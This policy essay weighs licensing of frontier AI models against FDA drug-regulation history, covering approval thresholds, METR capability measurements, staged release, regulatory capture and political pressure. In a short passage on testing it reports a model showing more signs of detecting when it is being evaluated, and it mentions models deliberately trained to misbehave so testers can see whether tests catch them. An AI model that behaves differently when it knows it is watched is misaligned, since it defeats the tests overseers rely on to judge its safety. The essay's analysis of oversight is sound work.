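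Drug regulators have begun to use this kind of reasoning more formally in Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. The FDA issued guidance on these trials for medical devices in 2010 and draft guidance for drugs and vaccines in January 2026, as *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) explains. A drug company can often find earlier evidence in studies of related drugs. AI developers have no collection of models known to have caused catastrophes, so they can't easily check how many such models their tests would catch. Researchers can train models to misbehave on purpose and see whether the tests detect it, but a model that goes wrong by accident may be harder to catch.

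Officials can also ask for more tests before they decide. Suppose a safe model brings a benefit B of 100 points, an unsafe one causes a loss L of 900 points, and a particular model is 95% likely to be safe. Approving it at once is worth 95 − 45 = 50 points on average. If a perfect test would delay the model long enough to reduce its benefit by 10 points, and the regulator would release it only if it passed, the expected value is 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 points. The test is worthwhile even though the model already met the 90% standard. It would stop being worthwhile if the delay reduced the benefit by more than about 47 points, and that limit would be lower for an imperfect test.

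### What errors and delays have cost in medicine

Thalidomide is the classic case for caution. *Certified Safe* reports 17 abnormal births from it in the United States, compared with thousands in Europe. At the time, the FDA had only 60 days to reject a drug, but its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept returning the application as incomplete because the evidence of safety was thin and there were reports of nerve damage from Britain. While the company was still trying to satisfy her, doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects.

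Kelsey's delay protected most Americans from a harm that the company had not properly tested for. But the warning came from patients in countries that had approved the drug first. An AI regulator could also learn from releases abroad, though a cyberattack or epidemic that began there might reach Americans before the warning did.

The best-known attempt to measure the harm from cautious drug regulation is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). After the 1962 law, the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half. Peltzman found little sign that drugs introduced after the law worked better than earlier ones, and concluded that patients had lost more by going without new drugs than they had gained by avoiding useless ones.

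Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that a simple count gives a useless drug the same weight as a breakthrough. Many of the missing drugs may have been no loss, since the review of older drugs that began in 1966 eventually found about three in ten ineffective. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) and found that research productivity had fallen in both countries, but further in the United States. This suggests that regulation caused some, but not all, of the American decline.

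The delay that critics of the FDA cite most often is its slow approval of beta blockers. Out of Control cites experts who estimate that thousands of people died each year because the FDA was slow to approve propranolol and related drugs. Such estimates depend on how many patients would have taken the drugs and how much they would have benefited. Faster approval could also do harm. In the early 1970s, British doctors prescribed practolol, a beta blocker that the FDA never approved, and it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens before its maker withdrew it.

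Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) argue in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* that the right amount of caution depends on the disease. A standard trial limits an ineffective drug's chance of passing by luck to 2.5%. Using data on how harmful each disease is, the paper calculates the limit that would minimise the expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, that limit is between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the standard, because dying patients with no other treatment lose much more by missing a good drug than by trying a useless one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it is between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the standard.

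*A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market foundation FEE, used an earlier version of this work to argue that the FDA is "far too conservative", but the prostate cancer result suggests the opposite. In that earlier version, also titled *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) write that criticising the FDA in either direction is "uninformed and vacuous" unless the critic specifies how much harm the disease does. They also trace the usual statistical thresholds to other industries, particularly manufacturing, and argue that trials should be larger when more patients will depend on the result. By that logic, a model with a billion users needs very large tests.

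These calculations were possible because a national study had measured the burden of each disease. An AI regulator could copy the method, but it would have to guess much of the data. The history of drug regulation still supports adjusting the standard to what is at stake. A single pass mark for every model would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

### The state of AI testing in late 2026

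The best-known measure of AI capability is the "time horizon" from METR, a non-profit that tests models. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Publicly available models could handle new, harder tasks of up to 27 hours. A regulator would need a measure like this to judge which models could carry out a long cyberattack on their own, although the time horizon is not a safety test.

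At that pace, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year. If a set of tasks is just hard enough for today's best model, then a year from now testers will need tasks about ten times as long. They also have to find out how long each task takes a person. Having three experts attempt each of 40 tasks that last 27 hours would take 3,240 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

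METR had already come close to running out of hard tasks at the start of the year. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) describes a collection of 228 tasks, only 31 of which took a person eight hours or longer. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that the estimate was "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. If a law had required a licence for models with a time horizon above 24 hours, officials could not have told whether Opus 4.6 needed one.

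Several researchers have since examined how far to trust these figures:

- The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of statistical method, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).
- Equal-looking jumps can be unequal. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, as Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.
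- Errors in the human completion times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but change the doubling time by less than 10%, according to ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*.

The overall trend is therefore more reliable than any one model's score. This is fine for forecasting, but a licensing decision concerns one model.

Scores may also be a poor guide to what models do outside tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. People disagree about why. Criminals may find real networks as messy as OpenAI's staff find real projects, in which case a test could exaggerate the danger,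 although a criminal who can attack thousands of targets doesn't need a model that succeeds 80% of the time.

Regulators will also need people to write new tests. METR asked models to design evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models did better than those of a year earlier, at a level METR called "borderline above the bar".

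OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's tests, described more signs than before that the model detected when it was being evaluated. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the system card in November 2026.

Outside testers depend heavily on the developer for access and for permission to publish. In October 2026, METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic to study how far AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. A licensing agency could demand this evidence by law, as the FDA does with trial data. But if the evidence stayed secret, outside scientists would still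 struggle to check the agency's judgement.

### Can testing keep up with new models?

The FDA takes 6 to 10 months to review a drug, which would be too slow for frontier AI. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and at the pace METR measured, time horizons would grow almost sevenfold during a ten-month review. Out of Control exaggerates the problem by comparing AI models that "come and go in just 10–15 months" with the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug, a figure that covers everything from the discovery of a molecule to its approval.

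A 45-day review, the period in Warner's September bill, would be much more practical, because time horizons would grow by only about a third during the wait. Many AI tests are also far quicker than drug trials. Some side effects appear only after a patient has taken a drug for months, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once and try a million prompts overnight.

Tests that involve people are slower, because novices need weeks or months to attempt laboratory tasks and red teams need time to find weaknesses. Developers could start this work on a partly trained model and repeat the most important tests on the finished one. For small updates, the regulator could reuse earlier results unless its short set of tests produced a surprising result.

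### Releasing in stages and watching for harm

Staged access, like Anthropic's for Mythos 5, would give a regulator more evidence than tests alone. Suppose 10,000 people each use a model ten times a day for a month. That makes 3 million uses, a thousand times the number of patients in a large phase III trial. If no use goes seriously wrong, and the developer would have noticed one that did, the rate of serious failures is probably below 1 in a million uses.

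A failure that happens once in 100 million uses would have only about a 3% chance of appearing during that month. On a service with a billion daily uses, it would happen about ten times on the first day of full release. Monitoring can therefore find problems that no affordable trial would reveal. Developers also have records of how many times people have used the product, a figure the FDA often lacks for drugs.

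Somebody still has to notice the harm and connect it to the model. A user who gets bad medical advice may never report it, and even the organisations that Claude models broke into during Anthropic's tests had not noticed. With open-weight models, the developer has no records to check. Carpenter and Ezell mention a proposal for an AI version of the FDA's adverse event reporting system. But they warn that, judging by medicine, standard ways of assessing the reports would take a long time and a lot of investment to develop.

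Where monitoring works, it can justify approving a model on weaker evidence, because a regulator that can stop the harm early faces a smaller loss L in the approval rule. If early withdrawal would cut the loss from 999 times the benefit to 9 times, the required probability of safety falls from 99.9% to 90%. This argument is strong when harms build up gradually, as with bad medical advice or a wave of phishing emails. It is much weaker for an engineered epidemic, which would continue after the developer had shut the model down. Carpenter and Ezell make a similar point about learning from experience in general, noting that society might struggle to recover from the most severe harms.

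The drug industry's record is also a reason not to accept promises of later study in place of tests. After five years, companies had completed 26 of 85 promised studies and submitted only 8 more for review, which left 60% outstanding. The companies were already selling their drugs, so they had less reason to hurry than before approval.

A five-year wait would be too long for a model that its developer may replace within a year. An AI licence could instead expire after, say, 90 days unless the developer had submitted the promised data and the regulator had renewed the licence. The developer would then have as much reason to finish the studies as it had to finish the original tests. To read the results in time for every frontier model and its updates, the regulator would need far more people than the federal testing centre had in May 2026.

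## Would the licensed companies capture the regulator?

A regulator that examined every frontier model would need staff who understand those models, and most people with that expertise work for the companies that make them. It would also rely on the companies for much of its evidence, and perhaps for its budget. Critics of licensing expect the companies to exploit this dependence.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry's interests, through the industry's intent and action. By this definition, neither a rule that happens to help a company nor a bad rule that officials adopted by mistake is evidence of capture.

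A licensed AI company could influence its regulator in at least five ways:

- Information: the company knows its model best and can choose what to reveal.
- Jobs: an official who hopes to work for the company may avoid offending it, and one who came from there may still have friends or shares in it.
- Fees: a regulator that lives on payments from the industry has a reason to keep it satisfied.
- Lobbying: the company can press Congress for a law that suits it before the regulator even exists.
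- Shared outlook: officials who spend years among the industry's engineers may come to think as they do. This is "cultural capture", and the officials may not notice it.

### Stigler's theory and its critics

The modern theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry generally acquires regulation and has it run for its own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each established company while costing each customer a few dollars, so the companies have much more reason to organise. One of Stigler's main examples was occupational licensing, which lets people already in a trade limit the number of newcomers.

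Airlines are another favourite example. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson in The Alpena News, notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk carriers (major airlines) in 40 years. Carpenter and Moss think this is probably the best-supported American case of capture, though they still see gaps in the proof that the airlines caused the policy. The board had to decide whether a route needed another airline, which gave existing airlines an obvious opening to argue against new competitors. A regulator that licensed AI models for safety would not have to decide whether the market needed another model.

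Stigler also recommended detecting capture by looking at who gains from a regulation and inferring its real purpose from that. Several later studies seemed to support the theory on this basis. Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that the 1962 drug law had reduced innovation more at small companies than at large ones. Mary Olson found in 1997 that the FDA gave faster approvals to companies with more employees, more research spending and more previous applications.

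Carpenter and Moss object that almost any rule costs some companies more than others, so anyone looking for winners will always find some. They are equally wary of a much-quoted letter from 1892, in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public with supervision that was "almost entirely nominal", and to side with the railroads more as it aged. The letter is good evidence of what one railroad lawyer hoped for, but not of how the commission behaved.

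### How a fair regulator can favour large companies

The most precise challenge to Stigler's method is a mathematical model. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, imagines a drug regulator that gives no company special treatment. It wants to protect its reputation for safety, but it is also under pressure from patients who want new drugs. It reviews each drug like this:

1. The drug has an unknown danger, μ, roughly the number of people it would harm in a given period. The regulator starts with an estimate based on other drugs.
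2. Trial results arrive over time. They partly reflect chance, but the estimate becomes more certain as they accumulate.
3. Approval would bring the regulator a political benefit, A, which is larger when many patients want the drug and have no alternative. It would also cost the regulator some of its reputation if the drug did harm, and a later recall would not repair the damage.
4. At every moment, the regulator can approve the drug or wait. Waiting postpones the benefit but brings more information.

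If the regulator knew the danger exactly, it would approve any drug with μ < δA, where δ is the rate at which it discounts the future. Because it is uncertain, it waits until its estimate of the danger is below δA by some margin, which shrinks as the regulator becomes more certain.

This gives an advantage to companies that the regulator already knows. After a trial of length t, the regulator's remaining uncertainty, measured as a variance, is

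S(t) = 1/(1/V + t/σ²),

where V is its uncertainty before the trial and σ² is the amount of chance variation in the results. Suppose differences between drugs contribute 1 to V, differences between companies contribute another 1, and σ² is 1. For a newcomer, V is 2. If a company already has nine approved drugs whose safety record the regulator knows, the company's part of V falls to 0.1, and V is 1.1. To get the uncertainty down to 0.5, the newcomer needs a trial of length 1.5, while the familiar company needs one of about 1.09, or 27% less.

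A newcomer may be just as careful as a company the regulator already knows. Carpenter shows that a familiar company can get faster approval than an unknown one even if its safety record is somewhat worse than average, because the regulator knows what to expect from it.

The first company to win approval also has an advantage. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug for it works for 60% of them. In the model, those 60,000 patients stop campaigning for new treatments. A second drug, equally safe and effective for 70% of patients, would help only 28,000 of the remaining 40,000, so the regulator feels less pressure to approve it even though it is better. Large companies can more often afford to be first. They can also survive a long review, whereas a start-up with one product may run out of money.

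None of this rules out capture, and a company with political influence would gain even more from being early. But faster approvals for large companies could result from either capture or familiarity. Carpenter suggests ways to tell them apart. For example, if familiarity is the cause, the advantage of size should shrink or disappear once researchers account for the number of previous applications.

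Suppose an AI regulator took 30 days to approve Anthropic's tenth model and 60 days to approve a start-up's first. Anthropic might have captured the regulator, or officials might simply know Anthropic's security and testing methods well. The delay would hurt the start-up equally in either case, but the remedies differ. Stricter ethics rules would not reduce an advantage that comes from familiarity, but published test methods and early advice for newcomers might.

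### Fees, jobs and delegated checks

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return has agreed to meet review deadlines. An application with clinical data now costs more than $4 million, and by the early 2020s industry fees covered about two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. The FDA used the money to hire more reviewers. The General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

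The fee programme benefited patients as well as companies. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs under the programme saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, compared with at most 56,000 years lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. But the deadlines may have led to some hasty decisions. Also in 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed their data.

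Both studies are mainly about the speed of review, and Congress could set deadlines even for an agency funded entirely by taxes. The way the programme is renewed is stronger evidence of industry influence. The law behind the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. No company can buy an approval, since it pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug. But the FDA could lose much of its drug budget if it let the negotiations fail.

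An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to charge than the FDA does. If five developers shared a $100 million budget equally, each would contribute $20 million, and a developer that stopped submitting models could force the regulator to cut its staff. The regulator would be less vulnerable to such a loss if Congress funded it, or if developers paid a compulsory levy that did not depend on how many models it reviewed.

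Many FDA reviewers later work for the drug industry. In a 2016 study, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad followed the careers of 55 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. In 2018, *Science* reported that 11 of 16 medical examiners who had left the FDA after working on a set of 28 approvals were working or consulting for companies they had recently regulated.

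These figures do not show whether the prospect of a job affected officials' decisions. Research on other agencies is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents tended to be of lower quality. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms defending clients against the agency had generally been tougher in their enforcement work, perhaps because tough enforcement showed off their skills. Frequent departures could also strengthen the advantage of familiar companies. Carpenter suggests that when officials leave and the agency loses their knowledge, companies with a wide public reputation may suffer least.

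The Boeing 737 MAX is a more alarming case. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has long let manufacturers' employees do some safety checks on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. About 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work. In a survey that year, 39% of the employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure from the company.

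During development, Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software much more power to push the plane's nose down. Important FAA officials did not know about the change. The software contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

Deceiving a regulator is different from capturing it, and the FAA delegated checks partly because it had too few specialists of its own. But aircraft manufacturers had also lobbied for more delegation, and Congress passed a law encouraging it a few weeks before the first 737 MAX crash. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who does the delegated work and banned companies from interfering with the people doing it.

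Salvador's plan for AI licensing borrows from the FAA, and an AI regulator would face similar pressure to delegate. A testing centre with 30 staff could easily end up checking developers' paperwork while the developers ran the tests themselves. This could happen even if every official was honest and wanted strict rules.

### How AI companies influence policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, companies' superior information and concentrated resources as conditions that encourage capture, and AI has all three. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most direct study of the problem. In 17 interviews in January and February 2024, they asked policy experts how companies were influencing American AI policy and which outcomes would amount to capture. Most of the experts worked in American government, universities or civil society,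 and four interviews were with people at European or British organisations. None worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

| Form of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by promoting voluntary standards or warning of a race with China | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics, for example through research funding and computing power | 10 |
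| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts were mostly worried that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors. One of them said holding back competitors was not currently a goal of AI companies, and another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Most experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

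The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before Congress was seriously considering a power to block models. Several experts expected more officials to move into industry jobs once there were rules to interpret. This was already happening in Europe, where Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision of the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

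Companies also dominate lobbying. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. Political spending has since grown sharply. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It favours a light national framework over separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Meta also set up political committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

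Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when an industry gets officials to weaken regulation or stop enforcing it. Officials can do this by overriding state laws, as federal banking agencies did in the 1990s and 2000s when they ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. A federal AI licence could do similar damage if it replaced stricter state laws and the regulator then enforced it weakly. The Senate negotiators' draft would have overridden state AI laws.

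Companies do not seem to overwhelm regulators with evidence in public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments that companies, universities and others sent to federal agencies about 40 possible AI rules and related requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The study concludes that companies probably do not capture the flow of information through public comments alone.

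This is only mildly reassuring, because counting citations does not measure influence and many important conversations are private. Nine of Wei and colleagues' experts complained that companies withhold what they know, and citing little evidence also fits that complaint. A licensing law that required developers to hand over their test results would reduce this problem if the regulator had staff who could interpret them.

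In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a darker view of industry and government. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers searched news articles about major global AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, in which companies use methods similar to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News reports are useful for learning which methods companies use, but they don't reliably show how often those methods work, because a private meeting that changes nothing rarely makes the news.

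### From Altman's testimony to the "cartel" charge

Soon after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, critics accused OpenAI of wanting to shut out its competitors. The investor Marc Andreessen warned that AI executives stood to profit from a government-protected cartel. His own firm invests in AI start-ups, which would benefit if there were no licences. Wei and colleagues note that companies often make accusations of capture that serve their own interests.

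OpenAI's later conduct doesn't fit a steady campaign for licensing. In June 2023 *Time* reported that the company had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. In 2024 it opposed California's safety bill SB 1047, as did Google and Meta. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

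The charge came up again in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Under the proposal, as Erickson's column describes it, the major developers would slow down together and let outside evaluators such as METR work inside their offices to verify it. Congress would require transparency and independent audits, and the government would help the developers hold their discussions without breaking antitrust law. Altman agreed to the same arrangement for OpenAI within a day.

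David Sacks accused the companies of trying to form a cartel and said that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Erickson added that a large company can easily afford the fixed cost of an audit but a start-up cannot. He also pointed out that the essay did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its sales grew, and that two of Anthropic's early investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have funded groups that campaign for AI safety.

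Kahn (2026) reported in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that President Trump resisted a slowdown and attacked Anthropic. But some people who wanted regulation also distrusted the companies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for opposing regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Carney (2026) argued in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big business had no need to capture rules it had created. Amodei appealed to Congress again around the start of December, and Terry (2026) reported "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

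By Erickson's account, Amodei proposed transparency and audits in September, which is much less than a licence. Erickson's warning about start-ups assumes that Congress would go further and create an approval process based on model size. That might happen, but the essay is weak evidence that Anthropic was asking for it.

### Does a company's support count against a law?

A company might support licensing to keep out competitors, but it might also believe its products are dangerous, want predictable rules, hope to look responsible, or wish to make rivals pay for precautions it already takes. Wei and colleagues' experts suggested several of these motives. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It also expects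 pressure from other groups, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers whose work AI threatens.

If a developer would support almost any safety law, its support for a licensing bill is only weak evidence that the bill favors the developer over the public. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that a bill would serve a developer at the public's expense. If the developer would support 80% of such bills and 60% of bills that serve the public, its support raises the probability only to 57%. If it would support just 20% of bills that serve the public, its support raises the probability to 80%.

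The details of a company's lobbying are better evidence of its motives than its support for a licence. A company that mainly wanted safety would presumably accept liability for harm, outside testing of its internal models and penalties large enough to affect its finances. If it supported a licence but fought all of these, or wanted a threshold that matched company size more closely than danger, the suspicion of self-interest would be much stronger. Erickson's point about liability is useful for this reason, although leaving liability out of an essay is not the same as lobbying against it.

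Carpenter and Moss would ask for more before calling a law captured. Someone who makes that claim should:

- offer an account of the public interest that others could challenge;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry meant to bring about this shift, and that its actions plausibly caused a significant part of it.

The United States has no AI licensing law, so Anthropic and OpenAI cannot already have captured AI licensing there. The claim that they have is a prediction that they will, and it could still prove right.

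There is better evidence that companies have weakened AI policy. Pressure from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks reportedly made Trump shelve his AI order in May 2026, and the version he signed in June shortened the maximum period for government access. That suggests that industry acted and policy shifted. To establish capture, a critic would also have to show that the longer period was better for the public, which supporters of faster releases would dispute.

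A licence could still be worth having even if companies were proven to have captured the regulator. Carpenter and Moss call capture "weak" if the public still gains something from the regulation, and "strong" if it would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. They suspect that weak capture is common. For example, if lobbying made an AI regulator accept too few tests for biological weapons, the remaining tests might still catch a dangerous model. But if companies persuaded the regulator to approve everything, the licence could be worse than having no licence, because the public would trust it.

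### Defences against capture

Carpenter and Moss compare abolishing regulation because of capture to amputating an infected limb when a milder treatment might work. Their book and Wei and colleagues' interviews suggest several ways to limit capture.

One safeguard is to require the regulator to publish its test results and the reasons for each decision, so that outside scientists could notice when it went easy on a company. Some results would be too dangerous to publish, such as a method for getting weapons advice from a model, and developers will try to stretch that exception to cover anything embarrassing. A court or an independent panel with security clearance could decide what to withhold. The regulator should also disclose its meetings with companies, though most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that transparency would be enough by itself.

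Outside advisers can make a questionable decision harder to hide. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's 11 advisers on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab voted against accepting the company's main favourable trial as primary evidence that it worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June anyway, and three advisers resigned. The advisers' objections helped prompt a congressional investigation, which criticised the agency's unusually close work with the manufacturer.

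Independent AI advisers will be hard to find because so many researchers depend on developers for money, jobs or computing power. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for universities and other outside experts. Sacks's complaint about METR deserves a similar response, even though METR has been open about Anthropic's redactions. If the government chose and paid the evaluators, developers would have less influence over them.

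The public could also have a paid representative. One chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book examines consumer advocates, whose job is to argue the public's side before a regulator. Such an advocate could challenge a lenient AI licensing decision that no company had reason to appeal. Courts can help too, but a company refused a licence is much more likely to sue than the scattered people a bad approval puts at risk.

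US law permanently bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they personally handled, but generally lets them advise the company behind the scenes. Congress could close that gap for AI reviewers and make them wait a year or two before joining a company they had regulated. But a long wait would deter some of the best candidates unless the government paid them while they waited. New officials who came from a developer should also have to sell their shares in it, which could be worth millions if the company goes public.

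The regulator will need to hire some people from AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which gives it knowledge that few career civil servants have. Wei and colleagues argue for more technical expertise in government and suggest making regulators' careers more attractive through better salaries and training. Officials who can run and interpret their own tests rely less on a developer's account of its model. Good pay would also make it easier for them to refuse a developer's job offer.

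Shared outlook is the hardest problem to fix, and many of Wei and colleagues' experts thought targeted measures would do little about it. It might help to hire people from different backgrounds, including some who have worked on aircraft accidents or disease outbreaks and are used to asking how a system could fail. Rotating reviewers between companies would keep them from growing too close to one developer, but reviews would be slower because the reviewers would know each company less well.

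## Could a government use the licence to punish or favour companies?

Even a regulator that no company had captured would answer to politicians, and politicians may want things from AI developers that have nothing to do with safety. The political pressure objection runs like this:

1. A licence lets officials block or delay a product that a company needs to sell.
2. The legal criteria are vague enough that officials can find a safety reason for almost any decision.
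3. Delay costs the company so much that it would rather give in than fight.
4. So officials can extract concessions unrelated to safety, such as softer answers about the president or silence about a bill.

Officials who can delay a licence could win concessions from a developer without imposing a delay or even threatening one. Suppose each week of delay costs the developer $100 million in sales, officials could hold up its new model for 20 weeks, and the concession they want would cost it $200 million. The full delay would cost $2 billion, so the developer would expect to lose less by giving in if it thinks refusing carries more than a 10% risk of that delay. If the law limited reviews to four weeks, the delay would cost at most $400 million, and giving in would make financial sense only if the risk exceeded 50%.

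A government could also favour a company by reviewing its model quickly while its competitors wait. This is harder to detect than a refusal, because the favoured company has no reason to complain.

Any approval system gives officials the power to block products. The objection that they could use this power to punish or favour companies is much stronger against some licensing laws than others, because legislators decide how vague the criteria are, how long a review can last and whether a company can get a quick appeal.

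### What politicians have done at the FDA

The best-documented American case is Plan B, an emergency contraceptive. In 2003 its maker asked the FDA to let women buy it without a prescription. The agency's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour and its scientific reviewers agreed, but in May 2004 the acting head of its drug centre refused the request, citing a lack of data on younger teenagers. The officials who would normally have signed the refusal declined to.

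In *Tummino v. Torti* (2009), Judge Edward Korman found that the FDA had acted in bad faith and under political pressure, some of it from President George W. Bush's White House. He ordered the agency to let 17-year-olds buy the drug and to reconsider the remaining limits. In 2011 the FDA's commissioner decided that the drug was safe to sell to all ages, but Kathleen Sebelius, President Obama's health secretary, overruled her, saying the manufacturer had not studied the youngest girls who might use it. Korman rejected this in *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013), calling Sebelius's decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". The FDA lifted the age limit that June, ten years after the application.

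Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, is an example of pressure to approve a product. On 28 March 2020, nine days after President Trump praised the drug at a briefing, the FDA authorised hospitals to treat COVID-19 patients with supplies from the national stockpile. Rick Bright, who ran the federal agency that had requested the authorisation, later said in a whistleblower complaint that his superiors had pressed him to promote the drug. The FDA revoked the authorisation after 11 weeks, by which time a large trial had found no benefit.

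The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 under an emergency power, without approving it for that use. The power requires only a reasonable belief that a product "may be effective", a much lower standard than for normal approval. An AI law with a similarly low emergency standard could have the same weakness.

That autumn the FDA resisted the White House, which was delaying guidance that would make it hard to authorise a vaccine before the November election. The agency wanted at least two months of follow-up on half of the volunteers. On 6 October it published this requirement in briefing papers for its advisers, which made it difficult for anyone to lower the standard quietly.

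In April 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14401, which told the FDA to give priority vouchers to "appropriate" psychedelic drugs. A voucher is a promise to review an application in one or two months instead of six. The voucher programme, which the FDA created in 2025 through an announcement on its website, gives political appointees a role in the initial approval decision. Patti Zettler, a law professor and former senior health department lawyer under President Biden, examines the order in *Beyond Psychedelics*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation.

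About a week after the order, the FDA issued three vouchers for psychedelics and allowed the first American trial of an ibogaine compound under its supervision. Zettler cites reports that Trump had seemed to promise the podcaster Joe Rogan that ibogaine would be approved. The order let the FDA choose which drugs qualified, and the agency might have made the same decisions without the order. But because the criteria for vouchers are vague, outsiders have little way of telling whether it would have.

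Nobody seems to have counted how many ordinary approvals involve political pressure, though there are some partial measures:

- The Government Accountability Office compared Plan B with 67 other decisions from 1994 to 2004 on selling prescription drugs over the counter, and found its treatment unusual. Of 23 applications that went to advisers, it was the only one the FDA refused after they had recommended approval.
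- Zettler searched more than 1,300 executive orders issued over three decades and found 11 that told the FDA to do something substantive. Trump issued seven of them.
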